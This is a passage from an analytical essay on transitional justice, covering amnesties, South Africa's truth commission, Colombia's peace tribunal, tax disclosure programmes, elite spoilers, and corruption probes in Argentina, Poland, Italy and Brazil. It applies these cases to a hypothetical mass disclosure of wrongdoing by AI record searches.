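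Amnesties passed after the fighting ended had better results. They were associated with a lower risk of renewed war, except when they explicitly covered serious human rights violations, as about a quarter of the 297 laws did. Dancy's explanation is that if a government pardons atrocities, future rebels learn that they can commit them without being punished.

According to Peters and Esala, Andrew Reiter found in 2014 that the amnesties most associated with lasting peace aimed at reconciliation and did not merely protect the government's own people. In 2017, Cyanne Loyle and Benjamin Appel found that the benefits of amnesties for peace grew over time. In 2020, Lesley-Ann Daniels found that amnesties could make a negotiated settlement more likely if they were written into law and not just offered informally.

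A selection problem affects all these findings. Governments may offer amnesties mostly in wars they are struggling to win, and such wars last longer anyway. Dancy's models include corrections for this, but nobody can be sure they work.

Evidence from countries that were not at war is more relevant to a disclosure by AI, but it is weaker. Dancy found no sign that amnesties for former authoritarian rulers reduced later repression, although a study he co-wrote in 2019 linked amnesties to slightly better civil and political rights. Olsen, Payne and Reiter (2009), in *Does Transitional Justice Work?*, give two reasons a new democracy might combine amnesties with trials. If the old regime has collapsed, the government can safely prosecute but can't afford to try everyone. If the old rulers negotiated their departure and still have power, an amnesty reassures them until the courts are strong enough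 for trials. A government facing a disclosure shock could have both problems, with far too many suspects to try and some of them still in office.

An amnesty prevents prosecution, but it can't make people accept the offender. Peters and Esala cite research in northern Uganda, where a conditional amnesty had been available to former rebels for two decades. Many of their neighbours still rejected them and made their daily lives difficult. People exposed by an AI search might likewise escape prison but still lose their jobs and friends.

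### South Africa's terms

The best-documented exchange of amnesty for truth is South Africa's. The 1993 interim constitution promised an amnesty, and a 1995 law set the conditions, which the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *Report of the Amnesty Committee* describes. Applicants had to submit a sworn form by 30 September 1997. The act for which they sought amnesty had to be a crime or civil wrong committed between March 1960, the month of the Sharpeville massacre, and 10 May 1994, when Nelson Mandela became president.

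The committee judged whether the act was political by considering the applicant's motive, any orders, the target and whether the violence was proportionate. It had to reject applicants who had acted out of personal malice or, unless they were informers, for personal gain. Full disclosure included saying who else had taken part and how they had concealed the evidence.

Amnesty ended all criminal and civil liability for the act, and prisoners serving a sentence for it went free at once. The government gazette published the names of those granted amnesty and what they had done. If the committee refused amnesty, prosecutors could still bring a case, but they could not use anything in the application or any evidence it had led them to. Without this protection, applying would have been reckless for anyone unsure of success.

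This protection would be harder to apply after an AI disclosure. If someone confessed to fraud and the committee denied them amnesty, prosecutors might find the same fraud in a bank's records. The prosecutors would have to show that the confession had not prompted their search, so someone independent would need to log every search.

People who applied for amnesty in South Africa had to tell the whole truth only about the acts in their applications. A policeman could confess to one killing that investigators were about to solve and keep quiet about five others. The amnesty committee believed the law left it no choice, but admitted that the criticism of this rule was "serious and substantial".

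The process also had nothing to offer innocent people. In some cases a court had convicted several men of the same political crime. Those who admitted guilt could get amnesty and leave prison, but those who denied it had to stay, even if their conviction looked wrong, because they had no offence to confess. The committee could only recommend that the president consider their cases. After an AI disclosure, anyone wrongly implicated would be in a similar position, because they would have to lie to be forgiven.

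### Applications and decisions

Parliament expected the work to take 18 months, but it took almost five and a half years. The committee received more than 7,000 applications about more than 14,000 incidents, and in April 1997 it had 13 staff to process them. It later had 94 staff and up to 19 members, who made the decisions. Only gross violations of human rights required a public hearing, at which victims could testify.

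By 1 November 2000 the committee had granted 849 of 7,112 applications and refused 5,392, according to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *Amnesty Hearings & Decisions*. It still had to decide 532. Most of the others were duplicates or had been withdrawn. Many applicants were ordinary criminals with no political motive, so the refusal rate makes the committee look stricter than it was.

At about 1,300 applications a year, the committee would have needed 69 years to process the 90,000 cases in the earlier example, compared with 45 years for the courts. To save time, a government would have to settle most applications on paper and hold hearings only for the most serious cases.

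### Who stayed away

Only 293 members of the former government's security forces applied. Of these, 256 were police officers, mostly from the Security Branch (the political police), 31 were from the army, and none were from the National Intelligence Service. Just five soldiers applied for acts outside South Africa, although the commission had concluded that neighbouring countries suffered the most from the security forces' campaign.

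The Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *TRC Final Report* attributes much of this pattern to the risk of prosecution. In October 1996 a court convicted Eugene de Kock, who had commanded a police death squad, on 89 charges and sentenced him to two life terms plus 212 years. He applied for amnesty and described what his unit had done, and the men he had implicated then applied too. Incidents involving de Kock account for 48% of the Security Branch applications. Other applications came after prosecutors investigated particular killings. Perpetrators who saw little chance of being prosecuted often kept silent.

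Fear of prosecution was one of several influences on whether people applied for amnesty. The army set up an office to handle requests from the Truth and Reconciliation Commission and staffed it entirely with former members of the old defence force. The commission came to suspect that this office discouraged applications. The army's former leaders also advised members not to apply for amnesty for acts abroad, because a South African amnesty could not stop another country from prosecuting them. The commission noted that some fighters from the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, had already served their sentences and wanted to clear their records or avoid civil claims.

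In November 1997 the committee weakened the requirement to confess by granting amnesty to 37 ANC leaders who had accepted collective responsibility without naming any specific act. The rest of the commission challenged the decision in court and had it set aside.

Confessions were especially valuable in South Africa because the old government had destroyed vast quantities of secret records. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission acknowledged that much of its success depended on security policemen who talked in return for amnesty.

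### Prosecutions that never came

South Africa's bargain required the state to prosecute people who had not received amnesty. *Justice Suspended in South Africa* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the commission left prosecutors with more than 300 unresolved cases in 2003. Most made no progress. Families of the dead took the government to court, and as part of a settlement President Cyril Ramaphosa created an inquiry in May 2025, led by the retired judge Sisi Khampepe. It is investigating whether anyone blocked the cases.

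Witnesses have contradicted one another. Silas Ramaite, acting head of the prosecuting authority in 2004, testified that the justice minister, Brigitte Mabandla, had told him to stop post-TRC prosecutions. Mabandla denied this in October 2026 (Thamm, 2026, *Former justice minister Brigitte Mabandla denies instruction to halt post-TRC prosecutions*). Ramaite's successor, Vusi Pikoli, complained to Mabandla in a secret 2007 memorandum of "improper interference" with his work. President Thabo Mbeki suspended him later that year, though Pikoli's office was also preparing to charge the national police chief with corruption. Mbeki told the inquiry that his government had not interfered and that the prosecutors should take full responsibility (Sokutu, 2026, *The NPA should take full responsibility for failing TRC victims and families*). There is also evidence that former police generals threatened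 ANC leaders to avoid trial.

According to Unfinished TRC (2026), a website about the cases, an earlier review by the lawyer Dumisa Ntsebeza, published in 2024, found that prosecutors were swayed from their duties. Diarra (2026) confirms in *Khampepe Commission Tests South Africa's Rule of Law* that the Khampepe inquiry's report is due on 18 December 2026.

Prosecutors have since reopened many cases. They told a parliamentary committee that they had 159 in hand, seven of them before the High Court, and had won two convictions, according to the Parliament of South Africa's *Justice Committee Cautiously Optimistic About TRC Prosecutions Progress*. Most perpetrators who stayed silent have so far been better off for it. People who remember this would have reason to doubt a future government that promised to prosecute everyone who did not come forward.

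### How victims' support fell

The political scientist David Backer interviewed the same victims in Cape Town twice, several years apart, and found that their support for the amnesty had fallen. According to Peters and Esala, victims at first saw the amnesty as a practical way to end the conflict, but many later thought it unfair.

A change in the sample therefore can't explain the fall in support, but Backer couldn't isolate its cause. In those years victims also waited for reparations and saw few prosecutions, while successful amnesty applicants had gone free immediately. Support might have held up better if the state had kept the rest of its promises.

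The study also gives reason to be cautious about early polls. Soon after a disclosure, people may accept an amnesty because they fear chaos. Once that fear passes, they may judge the amnesty by whether offenders told the truth and whether anyone else faced trial.

### Colombia's reduced sentences

Colombia offers people who confess to grave crimes a lighter sentence instead of an amnesty. Under the 2016 peace agreement, former guerrillas can get an amnesty for rebellion and related political offences, but not for war crimes or crimes against humanity. Those cases go to the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, which also tries soldiers. Its sentences depend mainly on when a defendant acknowledges the truth.

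| What the defendant does | Usual sentence for those most responsible |
|---|---|
| Acknowledges the truth fully and early | 5–8 years of restricted liberty and work that repairs harm, without prison |
| Acknowledges it late, but before judgment | 5–8 years in prison |
| Denies responsibility and loses at trial | 15–20 years in prison |

The court passed its first sentences in September 2025. Seven former leaders of the FARC guerrillas received the maximum non-prison sentence of eight years for a policy of kidnapping that had more than 21,000 victims. The sentence was to include work such as searching for missing people and helping to clear mines. Two days later, in a case covering 135 victims, the court sentenced 12 former soldiers for their part in murdering civilians and passing them off as guerrillas killed in combat. The soldiers' former commander, Publio Hernán Mejía, denied responsibility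 and so risked up to 20 years in prison.

Victims disagreed about the sentences. Ingrid Betancourt, a former presidential candidate whom the FARC had held for more than six years, was among those who condemned the leniency towards its leaders. Others gave more weight to the admissions. The FARC had long called kidnapping "retention", and its leaders now had to call it a crime. For families of the murdered civilians, a soldier's confession publicly cleared a son or brother whom the army had called a guerrilla. These individual statements don't show what most victims thought.

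Colombia's earlier Justice and Peace Law of 2005 offered former fighters lenient treatment if they confessed, apologised and provided reparations. Research in one region, cited by Peters and Esala, found broad support for holding perpetrators accountable but widespread dissatisfaction with how the law worked in practice.

The Special Jurisdiction resembles what a government would face after an AI disclosure more closely than South Africa's commission does. It compared defendants' accounts with a large body of official records and reports from victims' groups, so a confession had to do more than reveal that a killing had happened. But the process was slow, and the kidnapping case, which opened in 2018, took seven years to produce a sentence for seven people.

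### The offender's calculation

Suppose that an offender cares only about the expected punishment. The offender should confess if the cost of confessing, *c*, is less than the chance of detection, *p*, times the penalty, *S*:

*c* < *pS*

If the penalty is ten years in prison and the chance of detection is 5%, the expected penalty is half a year, so an offer of two years for a confession will attract nobody. If AI raises the chance of detection to 95%, the expected penalty is nine and a half years, and the same offer looks generous.

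This assumes that every offender the state detects stands trial. In the earlier example, courts could try only 22% of the 90,000 provable cases within ten years. The table shows how this limit affects the calculation.

| Chance of detection | Expected penalty if everyone detected is tried | Expected penalty if 22% of those detected are tried |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 years | 0.1 years |
| 25% | 2.5 years | 0.6 years |
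| 50% | 5 years | 1.1 years |
| 95% | 9.5 years | 2.1 years |

When courts are overloaded, offenders who are almost certain to be detected may still never be tried, so a two-year sentence in exchange for confessing is barely worth accepting. The policemen who ignored South Africa's offer of amnesty apparently reasoned this way. A government that relies on AI to find offenders therefore still needs enough judges and prosecutors to make the threat of prosecution believable.

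Confession can also bring disgrace. If disgrace is as bad for the offender as *D* years in prison, and the offer is a reduced sentence of *s* years, the offender should confess if

*s* + *D* < *p*(*S* + *D*)

With *S* = 10, *s* = 2 and *D* = 3, confessing is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is above 38%, compared with 20% if there is no disgrace. When detection is nearly certain, disgrace hardly affects the decision, because the offender will suffer it anyway.

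Real offenders are less calculating. Some will confess out of guilt, and others will refuse whatever the odds because their families don't know what they did. Most will have only a vague idea of *p*. De Kock's trial may have been so effective because his former colleagues could see that he was talking.

### What a confession is worth to the state

As detection becomes more likely, offenders become more willing to confess, but the state learns less from their confessions. If the state would discover an offence anyway with probability *p*, the probability that a confession reveals an offence it would otherwise have missed is 1 − *p*. At a 5% chance of detection, 95% of confessions reveal something the state would never have found, compared with only 5% of confessions at a 95% chance.

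A confession can still provide information that records lack. A bank transfer may prove that an official took money from a builder, but not who proposed the bribe or which inspector ignored the cracks in the building. An offender can also return stolen money that the search did not trace. An admission of guilt saves the court a trial and can end a victim's long dispute about what happened. These benefits justify a lighter sentence, but rarely the full amnesty that South Africa gave for information it had no other way to get.

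The offer should therefore state what a person must do in return. A government could require repayment and answers to the victim's questions, instead of rewarding people for repeating what is already in the file. It would also have to check the answers, because someone who knows that the records show only one bribe has a reason to describe that bribe in detail and claim it was the only one.

### Why the offer has to close first

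Suppose the state will accept a confession in return for two years in prison even after it has opened the offender's record. An offender who confesses early will certainly serve two years, while one who waits will serve them only if the search finds the offence. Even with a 95% chance of detection, waiting leads to an average of 1.9 years in prison, so nobody who decides by comparing expected prison time will confess early. If the offer closes before the record is opened and the full sentence is ten years, waiting leads to an average of 9.5 years.

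Closing the offer early also makes confessions more complete. People who don't know what their record contains risk losing the deal if they leave something out, whereas people who have seen the evidence can limit their confessions to what it proves. South Africa's amnesty applicants could often guess which killings investigators knew about, and the rules let them confess only to those.

The fairest deadline for confessing is probably the same date for everyone, before anyone searches the records. If the state opened some records earlier than others, officials could warn their friends to confess in time or open an opponent's file first. As with plea bargains, some innocent people would confess to be safe, so the state should check every confession.

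A disclosure shock might leave no time for these bargains. If a leak puts everyone's records online overnight, the state can no longer reward people for confessing before the evidence emerges. It can only reward repayment, explanation and cooperation, and it will have a weaker argument for being generous.

### Tax evaders and leaked bank data

Tax authorities have made similar offers to ordinary offenders for decades. Voluntary disclosure programmes let people avoid prosecution by reporting hidden income and paying the tax with interest and usually a penalty. Around 2008, bank employees began to pass client data to governments, and many people with secret accounts suddenly had reason to think they would be caught. This episode is probably the closest real test of how people decide whether to confess when they expect to be exposed.

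In 2009 the Swiss bank UBS admitted helping Americans to evade tax and agreed to hand over data on thousands of accounts. The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), opened a disclosure programme that year, and about 15,000 people used it within months. By 2018 the IRS had received more than 56,000 disclosures under this programme and its successors, and collected $11.1 billion. Annual disclosures peaked at about 18,000 in 2011 and fell to 600 in 2017, perhaps because most people willing to come forward had already done so. The number also fell because some people who had not broken the rules on purpose used a cheaper scheme instead.

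The terms became harsher as detection became more likely. The main penalty rose from 20% of the highest account balance in 2009 to 27.5% in 2012. From 2014 it was 50% for clients of banks publicly known to be under investigation. A taxpayer could not use the programme once the IRS had begun to examine them or had received specific information about their evasion from someone else.

German states bought discs of leaked data on Swiss bank accounts, often amid heavy press coverage. The economists Dirk Bethmann and Michael Kvasnicka studied North Rhine-Westphalia, the most active buyer, and found that more people reported themselves after these purchases. People could not know whether their own names were on a disc, and that uncertainty makes an early offer work.

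German law also avoids the weakness in South Africa's rules. Since 2011, a disclosure has had to cover every offence the person committed involving the same tax that can still be prosecuted, and since 2015 it has had to go back at least ten years. Someone who reports only the account at the leaking bank gets no protection from prosecution. Uli Hoeneß, the president of the football club Bayern Munich, hurriedly reported himself in January 2013 while a magazine was investigating a secret Swiss account. The court found his disclosure incomplete and sentenced him to three and a half years in prison for evading €28.5 million.

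Many tax evaders avoided confessing even when they feared detection. Niels Johannesen and colleagues used American tax records to estimate that enforcement led about 50,000 people to report foreign accounts, worth around $100 billion in total. Most began declaring the accounts without using a disclosure programme or admitting that they had hidden them. The state gained future tax revenue, but no admission of wrongdoing and often no back taxes. After an AI disclosure, some offenders might similarly repay money or correct old records in the hope that nobody would ask why.

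Such offers can also encourage new offences. The economist Dominika Langenmayr found signs that tax evasion rose after the American programme began in 2009, presumably because people expected a low penalty if they confessed later. An amnesty that covers only acts before a past date reduces this risk, unless people come to expect another amnesty.

These programmes are also an unusually easy case. Few people feel personally wronged by a hidden account, and the person who hid it can repay the treasury with interest, whereas someone who covered up a death has nothing comparable to give back.

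## Elite resistance and public backlash

A general or a governing party that dislikes the terms of an amnesty can sometimes change them or stop the whole process, while a tax evader can only accept or refuse them. Voters matter too, because leaders can end an investigation much more easily once the public has tired of it.

### What makes a spoiler

The word "spoiler" comes from research on civil wars. Stedman (2000), in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, used it for leaders and parties who believe a peace threatens their power, interests or worldview and use violence to undermine it. They become spoilers only once there is a peace process to undermine. Similarly, an officer who has committed murder may serve a new government loyally for years and turn against it only when a court summons him.

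Whether he then resists depends on the punishment he faces, whether he controls soldiers or institutions, and whether he has an acceptable way out. Suppose a successful revolt ends the prosecutions, and a failed one brings a total of *T* years in prison for the old crimes and the revolt. An officer who cares only about time in prison and expects *J* years if he stays loyal gains from a revolt if its chance of success is above 1 − *J*/*T*. The table compares officers who have no way out with officers who can settle for one year in prison.

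| Sentence for the old crimes | Total sentence if a revolt fails | Chance of success needed, no way out | Chance of success needed, one-year settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 12 years | 83% | 92% |
| 10 years | 20 years | 50% | 95% |
| 30 years (in effect, life) | 30 years | Any chance at all | 97% |

The worst offenders have the least to lose from a revolt, so a lenient settlement does the most to keep them loyal. But they are also the people victims least want treated leniently.

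Exile used to give rulers another way out. Krcmaric (2018), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, found that leaders who had presided over atrocities once went into exile about as often as other leaders. They are now about six times less likely to do so, because a foreign country may hand them over to a court. In *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (2018), he argues that this gives guilty leaders a reason to keep fighting civil wars, but also gives all leaders a reason not to commit atrocities. A sudden disclosure of old crimes would immediately give the leaders responsible a reason to resist. It would come too late to deter those crimes, though it might deter new ones.

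Stedman distinguishes spoilers by what they want. Limited spoilers have fixed demands, such as safety for their followers, and a government can often satisfy them. Total spoilers want all the power and reject any compromise. Greedy spoilers ask for more when the risk is low and for less when it is high, so a concession may only encourage them. Outsiders often misjudge which kind they face, and Stedman thinks they offer concessions too readily.

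In *Trials and Errors*, Snyder and Vinjamuri (2003) drew a broader conclusion: "Justice does not lead; it follows." They argue that a country should first make whatever bargains it needs to contain potential spoilers, including amnesties, and build courts strong enough to enforce the law. Trials that come too early may provoke violence and reveal how weak the courts are. Their examples of successful amnesties include the one El Salvador passed after its truth commission's report. Vinjamuri (2017) traces the warning to Samuel Huntington, who saw a risk of backlash wherever the army kept significant power.

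Dancy and colleagues later found no general rise in killings after prosecutions began, which counts against the warning. But governments that feared their armies may not have held trials, in which case the averages leave out the most dangerous cases. Argentina, however, held trials while its officers could still fight back.

### Argentina's trials and uprisings

Argentina's military rulers lost much of their authority when they lost the Falklands War in 1982. Raúl Alfonsín, who became president in December 1983, ordered the trial of nine commanders from the first three juntas. A military court stalled, so a civilian court took over. The prosecutors relied on the truth commission's report, according to a judgment in the database of the human rights organisation CEJIL. In December 1985 the court convicted five of the commanders and acquitted four. Two of the five, Jorge Videla and Emilio Massera,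 received life sentences.

Alfonsín had hoped to try the leaders and the worst torturers and leave most other officers alone. But the court's judgment called for investigations of subordinates, and victims filed many complaints. In December 1986 Congress passed the Full Stop law to reduce the number of defendants. It gave the courts 60 days to summon suspects before the remaining cases expired, but several courts worked through the summer holidays and summoned hundreds of officers before the deadline.

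At Easter 1987 a major refused to appear before a court in Córdoba, and officers led by Lieutenant Colonel Aldo Rico rebelled and demanded an amnesty. Huge crowds came out to defend the government, but army units ordered to put down the revolt were slow to arrive. The rebels surrendered after four days. That June, Congress passed the Due Obedience law, which Memoria Abierta's *The Due Obedience Act* describes as one of the government's commitments. It exempted officers below the rank of colonel from prosecution on the grounds that they had followed orders, except for crimes such as rape and robbery.

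Two more uprisings followed in 1988. Alfonsín's successor, Carlos Menem, pardoned many officers and rebels in October 1989, but another revolt broke out in December 1990 and killed more than a dozen people. This time loyal troops crushed it within a day. Menem pardoned the convicted junta leaders later that month.

The cases never closed completely. The Due Obedience law did not cover the theft of prisoners' babies, and police arrested Videla for that crime in 1998. Congress annulled both laws in 2003, the Supreme Court confirmed in 2005 that they were void, and trials resumed in 2006. According to La Voz de San Justo's *A 50 años de la dictadura militar* (2026), the court had also ruled in 2004 that crimes against humanity have no statute of limitations, and it struck down pardons in 2007.

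By 16 June 2026, Argentine courts had convicted 1,245 people of crimes against humanity and acquitted 250, according to *Estado actual del proceso de juzgamiento de crímenes contra la humanidad* (Procuraduría de Crímenes contra la Humanidad, 2026), a report by the prosecutors in charge of these cases. The trials have continued under President Javier Milei, although his government has criticised them (Grainger, 2026, *Trials into crimes against humanity press on amid political tensions*). In November 2026, a court in Mar del Plata sentenced another 15 former officers to life (Caldero, 2026, *Argentine Court Jails 15 Officers for Life*).

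### Did the trials endanger democracy?

The timing of the first revolt supports Snyder and Vinjamuri's argument. The juntas' trial had passed without an uprising, but officers rebelled soon after the courts summoned hundreds of them. The army's reluctance to stop Rico also suggests that Alfonsín could not have tried everyone in 1987.

However, concessions did not end the revolts. Three of the four came after the Due Obedience law, and the last came after the first pardons. The later rebels were angry about pay, promotions and the army's leadership as well as the trials. In Stedman's terms, they look more like greedy spoilers than limited ones. The uprisings stopped after a defeat and a pardon in the same month, so it is impossible to tell which mattered more. None of the rebels overthrew the government, although the country's armed forces had done so six times between 1930 and 1976. Rico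 later became a congressman and a mayor.

The record since 2006 suggests that Argentina only postponed justice. No military units rebelled when the trials resumed, because most of the suspects had retired and the armed forces had shrunk. There was still intimidation. Jorge Julio López, a torture survivor, disappeared in September 2006 after testifying against a former police chief, and nobody has found him.

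Many victims, though, never got a verdict. Of the 3,902 people whom prosecutors had investigated by June 2026, 1,791 had died, 1,261 of them before any verdict. Of the 519 in detention, 440 were under house arrest. If a government postpones trials until the suspects no longer pose a threat, many suspects, victims and witnesses are likely to die first.

Officers elsewhere also learned from the reopening that a later government can cancel an amnesty. Anyone negotiating for amnesty today would want a reason to believe it will last.

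### Skeletons in the closet

Poland's communists negotiated in 1989 with an opposition that would have every reason to punish them once in power. In *Skeletons in the Closet* (2010), Nalepa examines why they gave up power peacefully and why the opposition at first spared them. According to the summary in New Books Network's *Monika Nalepa on Transitional Justice in Post-Communist Europe*, she argues that the secret police had infiltrated the opposition, so opening the files would hurt the communists but might also expose some of the opposition's own leaders as informers.

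For example, suppose a party gains *G* from exposing its rivals and would lose *L* if all of its own leaders turned out to be informers. If it believes that a share *i* of them were, it expects to gain from opening the files only if *G* > *iL*. With *G* = 3 and *L* = 10, a party that suspects 40% of its leaders expects to lose 4, so it keeps the promise, while one that suspects 20% expects to lose only 2 and breaks it. Suspicion can deter a party even if it doesn't know who the informers are, and the communists, who knew much more about the files, had no reason to dispel that suspicion.

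This also helps explain why lustration came when it did. Over time, new parties entered parliament with fewer members who had been active under communism, so they had less to fear from the files. Former communists sometimes passed a mild law themselves because they expected to lose the next election to people who would pass a harsher one. Nalepa supports the theory with interviews with politicians, archives and survey experiments in Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. This is good evidence that politicians thought this way, but the three countries have similar histories, so it doesn't establish how often such a promise holds elsewhere.

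If an AI disclosed past wrongdoing to everyone, it would destroy this kind of insurance. Once the public knows which opposition leaders are compromised, the opposition can no longer protect them by keeping files closed. Neither side can threaten to expose the other, so a truce based on shared secrets fails. The parties still fear punishment, and each can now calculate exactly what it would lose under a given rule.

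Suppose that a governing party has 110 seats in parliament and the opposition has 90, and that AI finds serious wrongdoing by 44 governing-party members and 18 opposition members. Expelling them all would leave the opposition ahead by 72 seats to 66 until new members filled the vacancies. The governing party would want a milder rule, perhaps one that excused the offences most common among its own members. If both parties were about equally compromised, they might agree to forgive each other. But voters would know which politicians had been forgiven, which would give new parties a strong campaign issue.

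### Resistance without soldiers

Elites in a working democracy are unlikely to start with a coup. *Obstructing the Spoilers of Peace*, published by the Israeli security institute INSS, notes that opponents of a peace agreement who lack force may use institutions, legal procedures or the media against it. Elites can use the same methods against an investigation, and voters may not notice for years.

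One method of resistance is to create a body too weak to find anything. After Sri Lanka's civil war ended in 2009, the government refused to investigate alleged mass atrocities but set up weak accountability institutions. Kate Cronin-Furman calls these "human rights half-measures". According to Peters and Esala, her research suggests that they were aimed at foreign governments whose votes in international bodies Sri Lanka wanted to influence. A weak commission could not satisfy the government's critics, but it gave undecided states an excuse not to join them. If she is right, the effect of such a body on victims does not show whether it served the government's purpose.

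Governments can also weaken transitional justice from inside. Revkin (2026), in *Transitional Justice in Authoritarian Settings*, describes how Cambodia's leader Hun Sen, a former Khmer Rouge commander, negotiated a tribunal with more Cambodian judges than foreign ones. This majority gave the Cambodian judges an effective veto over disputed indictments, and the tribunal tried only a handful of ageing leaders. In Tunisia, the government of President Kais Saied dismissed the heads of the truth commission and the reparations fund. The Loop's *Why transitional justice fails without collapsing* calls such cases "captured justice", because the courts and other bodies stay open while politicians use them for other purposes.

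Revkin argues more broadly that authoritarian governments have adopted the language of transitional justice because it impresses donors and discredits rivals. Poland's Law and Justice party, which governed until 2023, used transitional justice measures against its critics under the pretext of "delayed decommunization". Rwanda's ruling party used information from the gacaca courts to track and intimidate opponents. After the Cultural Revolution, China asked people who wanted to clear their names for detailed personal histories, and officials used some of the histories to justify further surveillance. A government that invites millions of people to confess or testify after an AI disclosure would collect the same kind of material.

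The people who create these institutions can't always control them. Morocco's king set up a truth commission in 2004 that could neither prosecute perpetrators nor name them in public. Its hearings still raised expectations, and victims' groups held protests and sit-ins to demand more.

Revkin also cites *Transitional Justice and the Problem of Democratic Decline* for a negative correlation between transitional justice and democratic consolidation. That is harsher than the paper's conclusion that transitional justice may help prevent democratic collapse but not erosion. Revkin's cases show that governments can abuse transitional justice, but she did not choose those cases to estimate how often this happens.

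Selective disclosure may be the easiest abuse to commit with AI. If 30 politicians in each of two parties took bribes, the governing party could publish the records of 24 opponents and three of its own members. Every document would be genuine, but the opposition would appear eight times as corrupt. Checking the documents would not reveal the omissions, so someone independent would need to see the complete results.

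### Italy's Clean Hands investigations

Most of these cases come from dictatorships or countries that had recently been dictatorships. Italy was an established democracy in 1992, and within two years its investigators exposed corruption in nearly all the governing parties.

On 17 February 1992, police in Milan arrested Mario Chiesa, the Socialist manager of an old people's home, as he took a bribe of about $6,000 from a cleaning contractor. Bettino Craxi, the Socialist leader and a former prime minister, dismissed him as a lone rogue. Chiesa then began to implicate others. The prosecutors, of whom Antonio Di Pietro became the most famous, detained the people he named and often released those who confessed. Each suspect knew that others involved in the same bribes might confess first, so one arrest led to several more.

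Prosecutors across the country eventually investigated thousands of people, including hundreds of members of parliament. The Milan cases alone led to more than 1,200 convictions. Politicians tried to limit the damage. In March 1993 the government approved a decree to decriminalise illegal party funding, but the president refused to sign it. In April the lower house blocked several of the charges against Craxi, and a crowd threw coins at him outside his hotel. Later that year parliament gave up its power to veto criminal investigations of its members. Craxi fled to Tunisia in 1994 and died there.

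The table shows what happened to the parties' shares of the vote for the lower house.

| Party | 1992 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Christian Democrats (main successor party in 1994) | 29.7% | 11.1% |
| Socialists | 13.6% | 2.2% |
| Democratic Party of the Left (former communists) | 16.1% | 20.4% |
| Italian Social Movement (post-fascist; National Alliance in 1994) | 5.4% | 13.5% |
| Forza Italia | did not exist | 21.0% |

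The investigations were one cause among several. The end of the Cold War had removed the main reason to keep the former communists out of power, and Italy also had a currency crisis and a new electoral system. But voters had long known that politicians took bribes, and the political scientists Eric Chang, Miriam Golden and Seth Hill found that they did not generally punish deputies charged with crimes until 1994, after the press had covered the scandals intensively. This suggests that exposure has to be widely publicized, as well as accurate, to change how people vote.

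The biggest winner was Silvio Berlusconi, a media owner who had been close to Craxi and had founded Forza Italia months before the election. In July 1994 his government issued a decree restricting pre-trial detention for corruption, but withdrew it within days after a public outcry. Later Berlusconi governments weakened the law on false accounting and shortened some time limits for prosecution. Many defendants in the original cases escaped a final verdict because the time limits expired.

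The prosecutors' methods remain controversial. Critics accused them of jailing suspects to make them confess and of going easy on the former communists. The prosecutors replied that the law allowed detention and that they had investigated the left too. Several suspects killed themselves, including Gabriele Cagliari, a former head of the state energy company, who had spent more than four months in jail without a trial.

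Turnout barely fell in 1994, unlike in the Mexican experiment, perhaps because voters had new parties to choose from. The damage to trust may have lasted longer. The economists Arnstein Aassve, Gianmarco Daniele and Marco Le Moglie compared people who were just old enough to vote when the scandal broke with people who were slightly too young. Decades later, the first group trusted institutions less and was more likely to support populist parties. The comparison can't separate the effect of the corruption from the effect of its exposure, since people learned of both at once.

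### Brazil's Lava Jato

Lava Jato ("Car Wash") began in March 2014 as an investigation of money launderers in Curitiba. It soon reached Petrobras, the state oil company, where construction firms had paid executives and politicians for inflated contracts. As in Italy, suspects informed on one another, this time under a 2013 law that formalised deals with informants. In 2016 the construction company Odebrecht admitted paying about $788 million in bribes in 12 countries. By the time the Curitiba task force closed in February 2021, it had won convictions against 174 people and recovered 4.3 billion reais.

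Some politicians looked for a political solution. In a secretly recorded conversation from March 2016, Senator Romero Jucá said a change of government was needed to "stop the bleeding". President Dilma Rousseff's opponents suspended her from office that May, on unrelated budget charges, and Jucá became a minister. He resigned when the recording came out less than two weeks later, insisting he had been talking about the economy.

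Brazil's traditional parties survived better than Italy's. Rousseff's Workers' Party lost seats in the 2018 election but remained the largest party in the lower house. The centre-right PSDB fell from 54 seats to 29, while the small party that Jair Bolsonaro had joined rose from one to 52. Bolsonaro won the presidency with a campaign against corruption. Two years later he said he had ended Lava Jato because there was no more corruption in the government.

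Bolsonaro's strongest potential opponent, the former president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, had been unable to run because of a corruption conviction. Sergio Moro, the judge who first convicted Lula, then became Bolsonaro's justice minister. In 2019 the news site The Intercept began publishing leaked phone messages in which Moro advised the prosecutors on the case. Moro denied any wrongdoing and refused to confirm that the messages were authentic. In 2021 the Supreme Court annulled Lula's convictions because the Curitiba court had lacked jurisdiction, and ruled that Moro had been biased. Lula won the presidency again in 2022. The following year a Supreme Court judge undermined many other cases by barring evidence from Odebrecht's settlement.

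Companies did admit to the bribes and return money, but the judge's conduct gave guilty defendants the same grounds for escaping punishment as innocent ones. An AI disclosure would carry a similar risk because the records would include the investigators' own messages, and a country would learn about its prosecutors' misconduct just when it needed to trust their judgement.

Support for democracy in Brazil fell sharply while the scandal unfolded. According to the regional survey Latinobarómetro, 54% of Brazilians preferred democracy to any other form of government in 2015, but only 32% did in 2016 and 34% in 2018. Brazil was also in a deep recession and had just removed a president, so Lava Jato can't be the only cause. But the fall fits what Rivera and colleagues found in Mexico and elsewhere in Latin America.

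### Acting early against the old parties

In both Italy and Brazil, investigations helped outsiders at the expense of established parties. After a dictatorship, transitional justice is often partly intended to weaken the old ruling party. In her dissertation, *Transitional Justice and Authoritarian Successor Parties in New Democracies*, Romero (2025) tested whether acting early achieves this in 40 countries that became democracies from the 1970s onwards and still had a prominent party descended from the old regime.

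Successor parties to old regimes did worse in elections in countries that had begun transitional justice sooner. Romero examined five measures and reports this link for early truth commissions and leadership purges, but not for trials, wider purges or vetting. In surveys, voters were also less likely to support a successor party if their country had acted early or set up an early truth commission. Romero thinks such measures discredit the old regime and break up its networks before its party can adapt.

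Taiwan's former ruling party, the Kuomintang, won several elections after martial law ended in 1987, and parliament did not pass a comprehensive transitional justice law until 2017. Peru set up a truth commission within a year of President Alberto Fujimori's fall in 2000, but this early start did not prevent his daughter's party from winning a majority in Congress in 2016.

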